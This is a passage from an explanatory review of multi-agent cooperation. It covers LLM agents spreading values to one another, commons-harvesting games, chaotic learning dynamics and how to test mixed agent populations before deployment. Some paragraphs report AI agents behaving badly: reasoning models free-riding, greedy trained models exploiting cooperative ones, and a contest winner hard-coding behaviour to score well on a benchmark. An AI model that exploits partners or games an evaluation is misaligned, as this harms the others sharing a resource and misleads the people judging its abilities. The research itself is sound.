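Agents can each match their own culture fairly well while the group remains too uniform. Across the 18 models, the correlation between diversity and how closely agents matched their countries was only −0.12. Checking agents one at a time therefore doesn't show whether the group has the intended range of values. Agents that run on the same model also share its tendencies, so a group assigned different cultures may still react to a crisis in much the same way.

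### How far one agent's values spread

Values can also pass from agent to agent. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured how strongly an agent's answers follow those of the agents it has just read. They showed it answers from five others, some of which they had prompted to take an extreme position on one of 56 values. They then fitted a line

$$y = \beta \bar x + c$$

where $\bar x$ is the average score of the answers the agent read, on a scale from 0 to 10, and $y$ is the score of its own. If $\beta$ is 0, the agent ignores the others. If it is 1, the agent moves as far as their average does.

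The average $\beta$ was 0.41 for GPT-4o, 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B. If one of the other five agents changes its answer from 5 to 10, their average rises by 1 point, and a GPT-4o agent's score rises by about 0.4. So a change in one agent's answer has a modest effect on each agent that reads it.

The effect can persist if those agents influence others in turn. Liu and colleagues arranged agents in layers of five, with each agent reading all the answers from the layer before. They then changed the whole first layer and compared three values, with a $\beta$ of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. If each layer multiplied the change by $\beta$, 94 per cent of it would remain after three layers for the first value, 21 per cent for the second and 2 per cent for the third. In the experiment, the change likewise lasted through the layers for the first value and died out quickly for the last.

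A changed agent's influence also depended on its position in the network. It had more influence when it was central or when its answers could reach more of the final agents, and less when it also read many unchanged agents, because their answers diluted its own. Agents were more easily swayed by varied answers than by near-identical ones with a similar average score, perhaps because several agents making the same point in different ways look like independent support for it.

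Differences in the agents' instructions may explain why these results seem to conflict with the low rate of change that Atif and colleagues found. The *ValueFlow* agents had no assigned position on the value in question, while those in the conversation study reread their assigned values at every turn. Xu and colleagues' agents also had an assigned identity, and they shifted only slightly. If explicit instructions keep an agent's values from changing, agents with no instruction on a subject would be the most likely to adopt other agents' values. None of these studies compared the two kinds of agent directly.

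Liu and colleagues measured only what agents say, and CIVA's questionnaire has the same limitation. An agent that endorses its neighbours' selfish views may still take only its fair share of a resource, so we also need experiments in which agents can take from a shared resource.

### Fisheries run by language models

The best-known test of this kind is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. Members of a group share a lake of fish, a pasture or a river, and each month they decide how much to take and then discuss it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses the same rules without the discussion. In its version, the resource starts each round with at most 100 units, and whatever remains after the harvest doubles, up to that limit. The resource collapses if it falls below 5 units.

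Five agents can therefore take 10 each indefinitely. But one greedy agent can exhaust the fishery even if the others continue to take 10. If it takes 20 each round, the stock falls from 100 to 40 and grows back to 80, then falls to 20 and grows back to 40. In the third round the agents try to take 60, but only 40 remain, so the stock runs out.

In the original experiments, only a small fraction of models kept the resource from running out. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the models couldn't reason about the long-term effects of harvesting. This is a different problem from selfishness, so a group of altruists that can't work out how much to leave may also empty the lake.

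GovSim gave all agents the same role and rights, and its recent successors mostly vary things other than values. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns relationships between agents, and runs each team on a single model so that differences in ability don't create leaders or exploiters. Those differences are also a problem for studies that mix models in order to mix values, because a more capable agent may exploit the others whatever its values are.

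In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents write their own fishing laws as short programs and vote on them. In one condition, where the fishery can't feed all five, the agents readily draft laws that would remove a member to save the rest, but almost never pass them. Like the altruists' refusal to punish, this reluctance to harm an individual can leave the whole group worse off.

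*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to varying values. In its commons game, groups start with either altruistic or selfish strategies, and the resource is either plentiful or scarce. The agents have to work out the payoffs themselves. Each agent decides how much effort to put into harvesting, can give up some of its own payoff to punish others, and votes on a group norm. It also sees how some of the others have fared, so it can imitate the successful ones.

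These rules make too much altruism dangerous. Each agent has to consume a fixed amount per round, and a group counts as collapsed as soon as one member dies, so an agent that leaves too much for others could starve and end the run for everyone. Some language models also sustained cooperation better than others.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make agents more cooperative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* attributes most of GovSim's failures to poor foresight, but *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, free-ride in public goods games. The ability to work out what the group needs also lets an agent see what it would gain by leaving others to provide it.

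### When the models themselves learn

The agents above all had fixed weights, but in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models by reinforcement learning while the models played each other. The games were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games about dividing goods, one of which lets the players talk. To keep the models from recognising the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers left out its name and called the two moves A and B.

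Several open models initially tended to cooperate, but when each learned from its own reward alone, average rewards fell to the level of greedy play in all three games. Selfish Q-learners that play with fixed partners also end up playing greedily. The resulting greedy models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model that had not been trained this way and cooperated too readily.

Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment. In ordinary training, an action becomes more likely if its advantage, the amount by which it beats the expected reward, is positive. Here agent 1 replaces its own advantage $A_t^1$ with

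$$A_t^1 + \beta\gamma A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1$$

where $A_t^2$ is the other agent's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term (it has nothing to do with guilt or with the slope in *ValueFlow*). The sum shows how well agent 1 has done recently.

Suppose an action has an advantage of 0.3 for agent 1 and 1 for its partner, and $\beta\gamma$ is 0.5. If past advantages sum to 2, the total is 1.3, and agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat the action. If they sum to −2, the total is −0.7, and agent 1 becomes less likely to repeat it. The agent learns to help its partner when past advantages are positive overall and to withhold help when they are negative, without a value prompt for fairness.

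The models trained this way earned more together, and greedy agents couldn't exploit them. When the researchers froze one of these models and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner moved towards cooperation. All the games had two players, so the results don't show what would happen in a larger group where only some members had this training. The method also needs the partner's rewards during training, which a company could supply for its own agents but might not get from a competitor.

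## Why is the group outcome hard to predict from the individual designs?

A designer can know every agent's reward formula and the rules of the game and still fail to predict what the group will do, for four reasons. The designer may misjudge which behavior a formula makes optimal once other agents respond. The group may have several stable outcomes, with chance determining which one it reaches. The agents may keep learning without ever settling into stable behavior. Finally, the calculation needed to predict the outcome may be too large to carry out.

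### What a reward makes optimal

A reward formula doesn't fix an agent's policy. It fixes which policy is best given what everyone else does:

$$\pi_i^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_i} V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all the other agents. A designer who tests an agent with a few partners learns the best policy for those partners only. When the other agents adapt, or when the agent can choose its partners, $\pi_{-i}$ changes and the best policy may change too. This is how a norm against exploiting cooperators made defectors the preferred partners.

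Reward formulas also leave open how an agent achieves the result they reward. An envious agent that has fallen behind is rewarded for narrowing the gap, which it can do by picking more apples, by fining whoever is ahead, or by destroying a neighbour's apples, as the agents in Hughes and colleagues' two-room game did. Which of these earns the most reward depends on the map, the strength of the beam and how the others react to fines.

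A whole group cannot meet some objectives, such as target angles above 45°. McKee and colleagues report that the agents they examined, whose targets averaged 75°, acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets required. In such cases, the designer knows from the formula what all the agents would prefer, but still has to work out which of the possible outcomes they will reach.

If the other agents' policies stay fixed, finding one agent's best response is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, which a designer can solve by training. But the answer is only as good as the designer's guess about those policies.

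### Same values, different outcomes

In the Stag Hunt described earlier, two hunters who cooperate get 4 each, a defector gets a safe 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A selfish agent does better by cooperating if its partner cooperates more than half the time. Two identical selfish learners that start near that point can end up both cooperating or both defecting, depending on a few early moves. Both outcomes are equilibria, so even perfect knowledge of the agents' values doesn't help predict which one they will reach.

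Large differences between training runs are a possible sign of this. In McKee and colleagues' HarvestPatch experiment, the mixed populations with an average angle of 15° had a mean collective return of 553.4 and a standard deviation of 574.6. The mean covers 16 populations. Very different sets of results would produce those two numbers:

| Possible results of the 16 populations | Mean | Standard deviation |
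|---|---|---|
| Fifteen earn 697 and one loses 1,601 | 553 | 575 |
| Eight earn 1,110 and eight lose 3 | 553 | 575 |
| Evenly spaced from −352 to 1,458 | 553 | 575 |

In the first case, the design nearly always works but occasionally fails badly. In the second, it works half the time, and no population earns close to the average.

The first case seems the most likely, because the selfish populations averaged 587.6 and the mixed ones at 30° averaged 658.7, with standard deviations of only about 100. A loss of 1,601 is also plausible, since it comes to about 53 for each of the 30 agents, or roughly one hit each from the fining beam. The published figures don't show which case occurred, and a designer would want to know because they would deploy one population, not the average of 16.

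In Cleanup, the mixed populations at 60° averaged 318.5 with a standard deviation of 335.0. A split between populations looks more plausible here. Populations at 45° collected almost nothing and those at 75° collected 1,938.5, so 60° probably lies in a range where some populations learn to clean the river and others don't. Eight populations at about 643 and eight at about −6 would match the mean and standard deviation.

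Luck doesn't explain all of this variation, because each set of 16 combines four random seeds with four different spreads of values. At an average of 60°, a population of 30 with the widest spread contains about three agents above 75°, while one with the narrowest spread usually contains none. If those few agents do most of the cleaning, some of the variation comes from differences in values, and a designer could have predicted that part. Separate results for each population would be needed to measure it.

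Learning speed can also determine which outcome the group reaches. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) studies a very large population choosing between two options that get worse as more agents choose them, like two roads. In the main example, the roads take equally long when 30 per cent of drivers use the first one, and half the drivers learn three times as fast as the other half. The group is in equilibrium whenever the percentages of fast and slow learners using the first road average 30, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

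Even when all drivers want a short trip, which road they end up on depends on how fast they learn and where they started. Suppose half the drivers are slow learners and half are fast, and 20 per cent of the slow half and 60 per cent of the fast half start on the first road. If everyone learns in small enough steps for the traffic to settle, the paper's update rule leads to 17 per cent of the slow half and 43 per cent of the fast half using that road. If the fast half had started at 20 per cent and the slow half at 60, the rule would lead to 8 per cent of the fast half and 52 per cent of the slow half using it. The total on each road is the same in both cases.

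### Learners that never settle

Each agent's learning changes the problem that the others are trying to solve. This process sometimes dies down, but Sato, Akiyama and Farmer found in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002) that it can go on forever in rock-paper-scissors.

Their two players adjust how often they use each move. If $x_i$ is the first player's frequency for move $i$, $y$ lists the second player's frequencies and $A$ is the first player's payoff table, then

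$$\dot x_i = x_i\big[(Ay)_i - x^{\top}Ay\big]$$

The bracket is the difference between what move $i$ earns against the opponent's current mix and what the player earns on average. Moves that earn more than average become more frequent, in proportion to how frequent they already are. The second player follows the same rule. These are the replicator equations, which biologists also use to model evolution, and they approximate reinforcement learning when each learning step is very small.

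In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. As the players learn, their move frequencies circle around the equilibrium, one third for each move, without getting closer to it. This motion is regular, so an observer could predict it. Sato and colleagues then changed the scoring so that a tie gave one player a small amount $\epsilon$ and the other $-\epsilon$. For some starting frequencies, the motion became chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow exponentially.

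The paper lists the growth rates of small differences for five starting points. The first player always begins with rock half the time, and only its split between paper and scissors changes, with paper ranging from 1 to 5 per cent. Three of the five starting points led to chaos at $\epsilon = 0.25$ and four at $\epsilon = 0.5$. The fastest growth rate at $\epsilon = 0.25$ was 0.049, which doubles a small difference about every 14 units of time. Measuring the starting frequencies a thousand times more accurately would therefore extend a forecast by only about 140 units. Regular paths also run arbitrarily close to chaotic ones, so it is impossible to tell in advance which kind a given starting point will produce.

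Neither player has unusual values here, and there are only three moves. Adding a third player can produce chaos even without the special rule for ties. *Generalized Hamiltonian Dynamics and Chaos in Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Griffin, Semonsen and Belmonte, 2020) found it in ordinary rock-paper-scissors on a ring of three, although two players never produce it under the same equations. When players learn in larger steps, two players with two moves each can be enough for chaos, according to *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017). A fair objection, also raised in that paper, is that players caught in such a pattern would probably notice and change how they learn.

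Learners' mistakes don't have a consistent effect on the group outcome. In Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty's *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2023), learners that sometimes made errors could behave chaotically, but in other cases the errors suppressed chaos and led the players to equilibrium.

### How common is this in larger games?

Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games with 50 moves per player and random payoffs. Each player keeps a score for every move, called its attraction, and updates it with what the move would have earned:

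$$Q_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(t) + \text{payoff}_i(t), \qquad x_i(t) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i(t)}}{\sum_k e^{\beta Q_k(t)}}$$

The memory loss $\alpha$ sets how quickly old payoffs fade, and $\beta$ sets how strongly a player favours moves with high scores. (These are not the envy and guilt parameters.) If one move keeps earning 1 more than another, its lead in the scores grows to $1/\alpha$, and the player eventually uses it $e^{\beta/\alpha}$ times as often. Players with a long memory (small $\alpha$) therefore commit heavily to whatever has worked, so their opponents have more to react to.

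Whether the two players' strategies settled depended mainly on the length of their memories and on $\Gamma$, the correlation between their payoffs. At $\Gamma = -1$, one player wins exactly what the other loses. Strategies usually settled when memories were short, especially when $\Gamma$ was close to $-1$. When memories were long and payoffs were closer to uncorrelated, strategies often cycled or became chaotic. In the most chaotic example, a player could choose a move often for a while and then choose it with a probability as low as $10^{-72}$.

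Galla and Farmer compared their settings with learning parameters that economists had fitted to people's play in laboratory games, and concluded that real decisions may well fall near or inside the chaotic range. But those laboratory games had few moves, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, added more players. For games with uncorrelated payoffs and very many moves, they derived that learning settles at a single outcome only if

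$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} > \sqrt{e\,(p-1)}$$

where $p$ is the number of players and $e \approx 2.718$. The last column below converts this limit into the longest memory that still allows learning to settle, for $\beta = 0.01$ in the paper's scaled units.

| Players | Minimum α/β | Longest time for a payoff's influence to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 42 rounds |
| 5 | 3.3 | 21 rounds |
| 10 | 4.9 | 14 rounds |
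| 30 | 8.9 | 7 rounds |

Players that settle in pairs may not settle in a group of ten, even with the same learning rule. Simulations with two to five players showed the predicted trend, but matched the prediction less closely with five players, for whom the researchers could simulate only four moves each.

Beyond the limit, the dynamics depend on whether the players' interests conflict. Among players with long memories, Sanders and colleagues mostly found chaos when payoffs were negatively correlated. When payoffs were positively correlated, learning settled at one of several outcomes, depending on where it started. Aligning agents' interests therefore tends to prevent chaos, but the outcome is still hard to predict without knowing the starting point.

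Some games looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so an experimenter who stopped one early would misclassify it as chaotic.

### A small change in exploration

The amount of exploration, which designers usually treat as a technical setting, can determine what the group does. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) analyses a smooth version of Q-learning with an exploration rate $\delta$. When learning settles, each agent chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{r/\delta}$, where $r$ is the action's expected reward. The agent chooses almost at random when $\delta$ is high and nearly always takes the best action when $\delta$ is near zero.

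Consider a Stag Hunt in which the safe payoff is 3 instead of 2. If both agents cooperate with probability $p$, cooperating is worth $4p$ and defecting 3, so a stable cooperation rate has to satisfy

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4p-3)/\delta}}$$

Solving this for different exploration rates gives the following.

| δ | Stable cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | Nearly 100%, or nearly 0% |
| 0.20 | 99%, or nearly 0% |
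| 0.27 | 95%, or nearly 0% |
| 0.28 | Nearly 0% |
| 1.00 | 6% |

Two cooperating agents hardly react as $\delta$ rises from 0.10 to 0.27. At 0.28, the cooperative outcome no longer exists, and cooperation falls from 95 per cent to almost nothing. Lowering $\delta$ again doesn't restore cooperation, because mutual defection is also stable at every lower rate. Someone who saw only the final setting of 0.10 couldn't tell whether the agents had settled into cooperation or mutual defection.

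The same jump can also help. If the safe payoff is 1, raising $\delta$ from 0.27 to 0.28 moves a pair that is stuck in defection to nearly complete cooperation. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that for any factor, however large, there is a game where a period of exploration makes every agent better off by that factor and another where it makes every agent worse off by that factor.

Exploration can also favour one agent over another. In games with more than one equilibrium, such as the Stag Hunt, *Evolution of noisy learning in games* found cases where a certain amount of noise in a player's choices helped that player reach its preferred equilibrium.

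### What is hard to compute

Every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random between moves, but finding one can be very difficult. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) cites a 2006 proof by Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou that the general problem is PPAD-hard.

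Every problem in the class PPAD has a solution, because following a path from a known starting point eventually leads to one. But the path may be exponentially long, and nobody knows a general shortcut. "Hard" means that a fast method for finding equilibria would also give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Nobody has proved that such a method can't exist, but computer scientists widely doubt that it does.

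This matters for learning agents because learning is also a computation. If an efficient learning rule quickly reached an equilibrium in every game, running it would be a fast way to find equilibria. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved efficiently, any efficient learning rule must fail to reach equilibrium quickly in some games. In those games, a correct equilibrium analysis might not describe what the agents do.

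A game's full payoff table can be too large to write down. Sanders and colleagues point out that a game with ten players and ten moves each needs a table of 100 billion payoffs. A gridworld has short rules, but its payoff table would be even larger, because an agent that acts for 1,000 steps has vastly more than ten policies to choose from.

Andrade and colleagues proved that learning in two-player games can closely follow any smooth system that changes over time according to fixed equations and stays within a bounded region of a simple shape. For any margin of error and any length of time, there is a game whose learning, under the replicator equations, stays within that margin of the system for that long. As an example, they built a game with 11 moves whose learning reproduces the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model from 1963 that became the standard illustration of chaos.

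The learners in that game perform well by a common standard. Their regret, the average amount by which the best single move would have outperformed them, goes to zero. Knowing that agents are guaranteed low regret therefore gives us almost no information about how they will behave at a given time. The title of a later paper, *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022), makes the stronger claim that such learning can carry out any computation. If so, no procedure can answer every question about where learning will lead, for the same reason that none can determine whether an arbitrary computer program will stop.

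These worst-case theorems prove that very difficult games exist, but not how often they arise in practice. Andrade and colleagues chose the payoffs to produce the behaviour they wanted, and the learners have to start from a special set of strategies. Although finding an equilibrium is hard in general, it takes only a few seconds for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

The studies of random games cover typical cases, but only among games whose payoffs have no structure. In a random game, what a player earns from one combination of moves gives no information about what it would earn from any other. In Harvest, taking similar numbers of apples has similar effects. Social dilemmas might therefore be much easier to predict than random games, or they might be harder for some other reason, and these results don't show which.

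A designer may not need to find the equilibrium, because running the agents shows where their learning leads. This works well as long as the learning settles and small differences at the start don't change the outcome.

### Where prediction works

Learning provably settles in some kinds of game. The best known are the potential games mentioned earlier, in which a single quantity goes up whenever any agent changes its action to its own advantage. In the slightly broader class of weighted potential games, there is a function $\phi$ of everyone's actions and a positive weight $w_i$ for each agent, such that

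$$\text{gain to agent } i \text{ from changing its action} = w_i \times \text{change in } \phi$$

Agents that pursue their own rewards then all increase $\phi$, so they can't cycle. Leonardos and Piliouras proved that their smooth Q-learners converge in every such game, even if each agent has a different exploration rate.

A game can still be a potential game when its agents have different values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with SVO angle $\theta$ gains $3\sin\theta - \cos\theta$ by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The sum of these gains over the cooperating agents is a potential for any mix of angles. If every agent maximises the group's total payoff, that total is also a potential. But the theorem guarantees only that learning will settle. The Stag Hunt is a potential game too, and its learners can settle at either outcome.

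The two-road population is also a potential game, but Bielawski and colleagues' drivers update in separate rounds, and the size of their steps matters. If a share $X$ of drivers used the first road in the last round, a driver with learning rate $a$ multiplies its odds of using that road by $e^{-a(X-0.3)}$. The table shows a population of identical drivers that starts with 40 per cent on the first road.

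| Round | Learning rate 5 | Learning rate 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 29% | 8% |
| 2 | 30% | 87% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 30% | 3% |
| 5 | 30% | 87% |

When drivers choosing between two roads learn fast, they all leave the crowded road at once, find the other one crowded and all come back. Bielawski and colleagues proved that the traffic settles if everyone learns slowly enough, and that it becomes chaotic if everyone learns fast enough, unless the two roads are exactly alike.

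But they also proved that the average over time and over all drivers approaches 30 per cent, whatever the drivers' learning rates and starting points. Rounds 2 to 4 of the fast column already average 30 per cent. The result gives a mathematical basis to an older finding about the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if fewer than about 60 per cent of the town goes. In simulations, attendance never settled, but its average stayed close to 60 per cent.

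Average traffic on a road can match the prediction even when travel times are much worse than predicted. Over rounds 2 to 4, the fast learners' average travel time is about 78 per cent higher than at equilibrium, because most of them are usually on the crowded road. Individual drivers are also harder to predict than total traffic, because the average for one type of driver depends on how fast everyone learns. Average traffic is therefore useful for deciding how wide to build the road, but it is a poor guide to how long people will spend in traffic.

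Sanders and colleagues suggest that the ratio of $\beta$ to $\alpha$, together with the number of players and the correlation of their payoffs, indicates whether a group is likely to settle, though not where. The ratio is similar to the single number that engineers can often use to tell whether a fluid will flow smoothly or become turbulent, without calculating the flow.

Measuring how individual agents respond to each other can support a more specific forecast. Fischbacher and Gächter had students individually fill in contribution tables, which reproduced much of the decline in the groups' contributions. Liu and colleagues' 2026 study of language-model agents measured how strongly one agent's answers follow those of others, which roughly indicated how far a change would travel through a network. Both forecasts assume that agents keep responding in the same way, but learning can change their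 responses. Such forecasts can also be sensitive to small errors. In the example of ten conditional cooperators, misjudging one agent's threshold by 1 changed the forecast from nine cooperators to none.

### How much comes from differing values?

Much of the difficulty arises even when agents have the same values. Andrade and colleagues' theorem applies to two players with the same payoff table and the same strategy, and the fast drivers in the table above are identical. With identical drivers, the traffic stops settling at a learning rate of about 9.5. In the example where half learn three times as fast as the rest, this happens at an only slightly lower average rate of about 9.1.

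McKee and colleagues' results don't show that mixed populations are generally less consistent than uniform ones. In Cleanup, the standard deviation was 42 per cent of the mean for uniform altruists and 29 per cent for the mixed populations at 75°. In HarvestPatch, it was 16 per cent for uniform altruists and 20 per cent for the mixed populations. There were only four uniform populations of each kind, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

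In some games, different values make learning easier to predict. Suppose two agents play a random game in which their game rewards are uncorrelated, and each has an SVO angle under the weighted-sum formula. The correlation between their total rewards is then

$$\Gamma = \sin(\theta_1 + \theta_2)$$

| SVO angles | Correlation between total rewards |
|---|---|
| 0° and 0° | 0 |
| 0° and 45° | 0.71 |
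| 0° and 90° | 1 |
| 45° and 45° | 1 |
| 90° and 90° | 0 |

Two altruists who each care only about the other's reward are no better aligned than two selfish agents, because they have just swapped payoffs. A selfish agent and an altruist are perfectly aligned, since both want the selfish agent to do well. Sanders and colleagues' results imply that this mixed pair should settle even with long memories, although possibly at one of several outcomes, whereas two altruists or two selfish agents may not settle at all.

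Combining different kinds of value can have the opposite effect. For example, an agent at 20° might be paired with an inequity-averse agent ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$) in the Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gets 5. The agent at 20° does best by doing the opposite of its partner, as shown earlier, while the inequity-averse agent does best by copying its partner.

If both agents start by cooperating and take turns responding, the 20° agent defects first, and then the inequity-averse agent defects too. The 20° agent then goes back to cooperating, the inequity-averse agent does the same, and the cycle repeats. Two 20° agents would settle with one exploiting the other, and two inequity-averse agents would settle on mutual cooperation or mutual defection, so a designer who studied each type only among its own kind would have no reason to expect the cycle.

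## How can a mixed population be tested before it is deployed?

A designer who puts the 20° agent and the inequity-averse agent in the same game will see them cycle within a few rounds. But there are usually too many possible groups to test them all. Tennant and colleagues had nine types of agent and 16 places to fill, which allows 735,471 mixtures. They trained nine of those mixtures. After deployment, the agents may also meet others that their designer didn't build.

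### Partners the agents have never met

Agents that train together adapt to each other's behavior, and can do well together without learning anything that works with unfamiliar agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a set of tests for this problem. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) extended these tests to more than 50 games, including versions of Harvest and Cleanup, and over 250 test scenarios.

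The designer first trains a group of agents, called the focal population, in one of the games for any length of time. In the test, the focal agents play the same game with a background population of agents they have never met. In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test measures whether they keep cooperating when a few strangers join. In visitor mode, they are the minority, and the test is often whether a newcomer can pick up the majority's conventions. The main score is the focal agents' average game reward.

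A selfish visitor would get a high average score by exploiting agents that always yield, as Savcı's did. Agapiou and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the background agents' average return and how equally they share it. The agents don't learn during the test, so it can detect a defection cascade that arises from responses they have already learned, but not one that would develop as they continued to learn.

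The test can also change the mixture of agents. Agapiou and colleagues filled each focal place by drawing at random from the trained agents, and could draw the same agent more than once. Suppose one envious agent keeps four selfish ones from eating all the apples in the game Harvest, as in Hughes and colleagues' experiment. Filling five focal places by random draws from this group would leave out the envious agent in about a third of episodes ($0.8^5$).

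A high score doesn't necessarily require cooperation. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams competed on 51 held-out scenarios. The top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no cooperative ability, and some lower-scoring entries seemed to cooperate better. The organisers said the winner had hard-coded its behaviour for particular games.

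Concordia adapts this approach to language-model agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams entered agents that haggled over prices, decided whether to join a strike and negotiated an alliance between villages. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). They did worse when a scenario called for persuasion, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

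Every team had to use the same small model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so these scores are a poor guide to how current agents would perform. The contest is more useful as evidence that held-out tests are necessary, because several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones.

### Training against partners with different values

If an agent does badly with strangers, its designer can try training it with more varied partners. Madhushani and colleagues used SVO to produce such partners in the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, as well as in Chicken. In Chicken, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, that player gets 5 and the cooperator gets 2.

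The agents played these games in a gridworld, where they collected green tokens for cooperation and red ones for defection. When one agent hit the other with a beam, both received a payoff based on the tokens they held. An agent with three green tokens and one red token counted as cooperating three quarters of the time.

For each game, the researchers trained four agents with SVO angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. (An agent with a negative angle loses reward when others gain.) These agents learned clearly different mixtures of red and green, whereas four selfish agents trained for comparison behaved much alike. The researchers then froze the policies of both groups and trained a separate new selfish agent against each group.

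The researchers then ran both new agents through Melting Pot's tests. Each two-player game had ten scenarios, with partners such as an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and a tit-for-tat player. They also tried adding earlier, less skilled versions of the training partners. They used three random seeds throughout, and scaled the scores so that the worst agent in each scenario got 0 and the best got 1.

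| Game | Partners with different values | The same, plus earlier versions | Selfish partners | The same, plus earlier versions | Trained on the test partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.847 | 0.988 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.668 | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.958 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.702 | 0.777 | 0.783 | 1.000 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.764 | 0.612 | 0.846 | 0.900 |

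In the Stag Hunt, an agent does best by making the same move as its partner. The selfish partners had all learned to defect, so the agent trained with them always defected too. The agent trained with varied partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and mostly defect against defectors. Its advantage was only 0.02 across three seeds, which is weak evidence. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 instead of 2 under Madhushani and colleagues' payoff table, although they write that the agent lost nothing when it occasionally did so.

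In Chicken, the best response is the opposite of the partner's move, and the agent trained with varied partners also learned this. Yet it scored lower than the agent trained with selfish partners, apparently because it had met many partners that mostly cooperated or mostly defected, but few in between. If a partner cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating yields $2 + p$ on average and defecting yields $5p$, so cooperating is better whenever $p$ is below 1/2. Some test partners cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, so cooperating with them was the better choice, and the agent trained with selfish partners did so more often.

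In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to any partner whose behaviour is fixed. The four SVO agents had each learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what their partner did, so the new agent learned to defect against everyone. But six of the ten test scenarios involved partners that reacted to its behaviour. One such partner cooperated until the first defection, then defected for the rest of the episode. Always defecting against this partner earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 over three interactions, compared with 9 for cooperating.

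This explains why both agents did much worse than the one trained on the test partners. It doesn't explain why the agent trained with varied partners did worse than the one trained with selfish partners, since both always defected. Madhushani and colleagues offer no explanation for this difference.

The SVO agents differed in how much they cooperated, but none rewarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding partners that reciprocate would probably help, since other selfish agents have learned to cooperate with such partners. In Externality Mushrooms, varying the partners' skill helped much more than varying their values. Adding earlier versions of the selfish partners raised the score from 0.612 to 0.846.

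### Varying the mixture

A designer can test how many agents of one kind a group can absorb by keeping the game and group size fixed and varying the share of agents who hold one value, as the CIVA researchers did in steps of 25 percentage points.

In a group of 15, setting the exact number of changed agents is better than drawing each agent's value at random. The designer should first do a rough sweep over the whole range, because more agents with a given value don't always make things worse. In Brown's traffic model, for example, altruists can do the most harm when they make up half the drivers. If the group does well with no changed agents and collapses with 15, and each added agent can only make things worse, the designer can find the tipping point in four steps by repeatedly halving the range.

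The designer should also run the sweep twice, starting once from a cooperating group and once from a defecting one. If the two runs give different results for some mixture, that mixture probably has more than one stable outcome.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, also recommends increasing the number of agents to look for tipping points. For language-model agents, it suggests rewording prompts without changing their meaning, because small differences in wording can change how the group behaves.

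### How many runs are enough?

Suppose one run in ten ends in collapse. A designer who does five runs will see no collapse with probability $0.9^5$, so they will miss the problem 59 per cent of the time. To reduce the chance of missing it to 5 per cent, they need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs, where $p$ is the collapse rate. This comes to 29 runs if one in ten collapses and 299 if one in a hundred does.

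| Runs without a collapse | Chance of this result if one run in ten collapses | Collapse rate that would give this result 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 63% |
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 20 | 12% | 14% |
| 29 | 5% | 10% |
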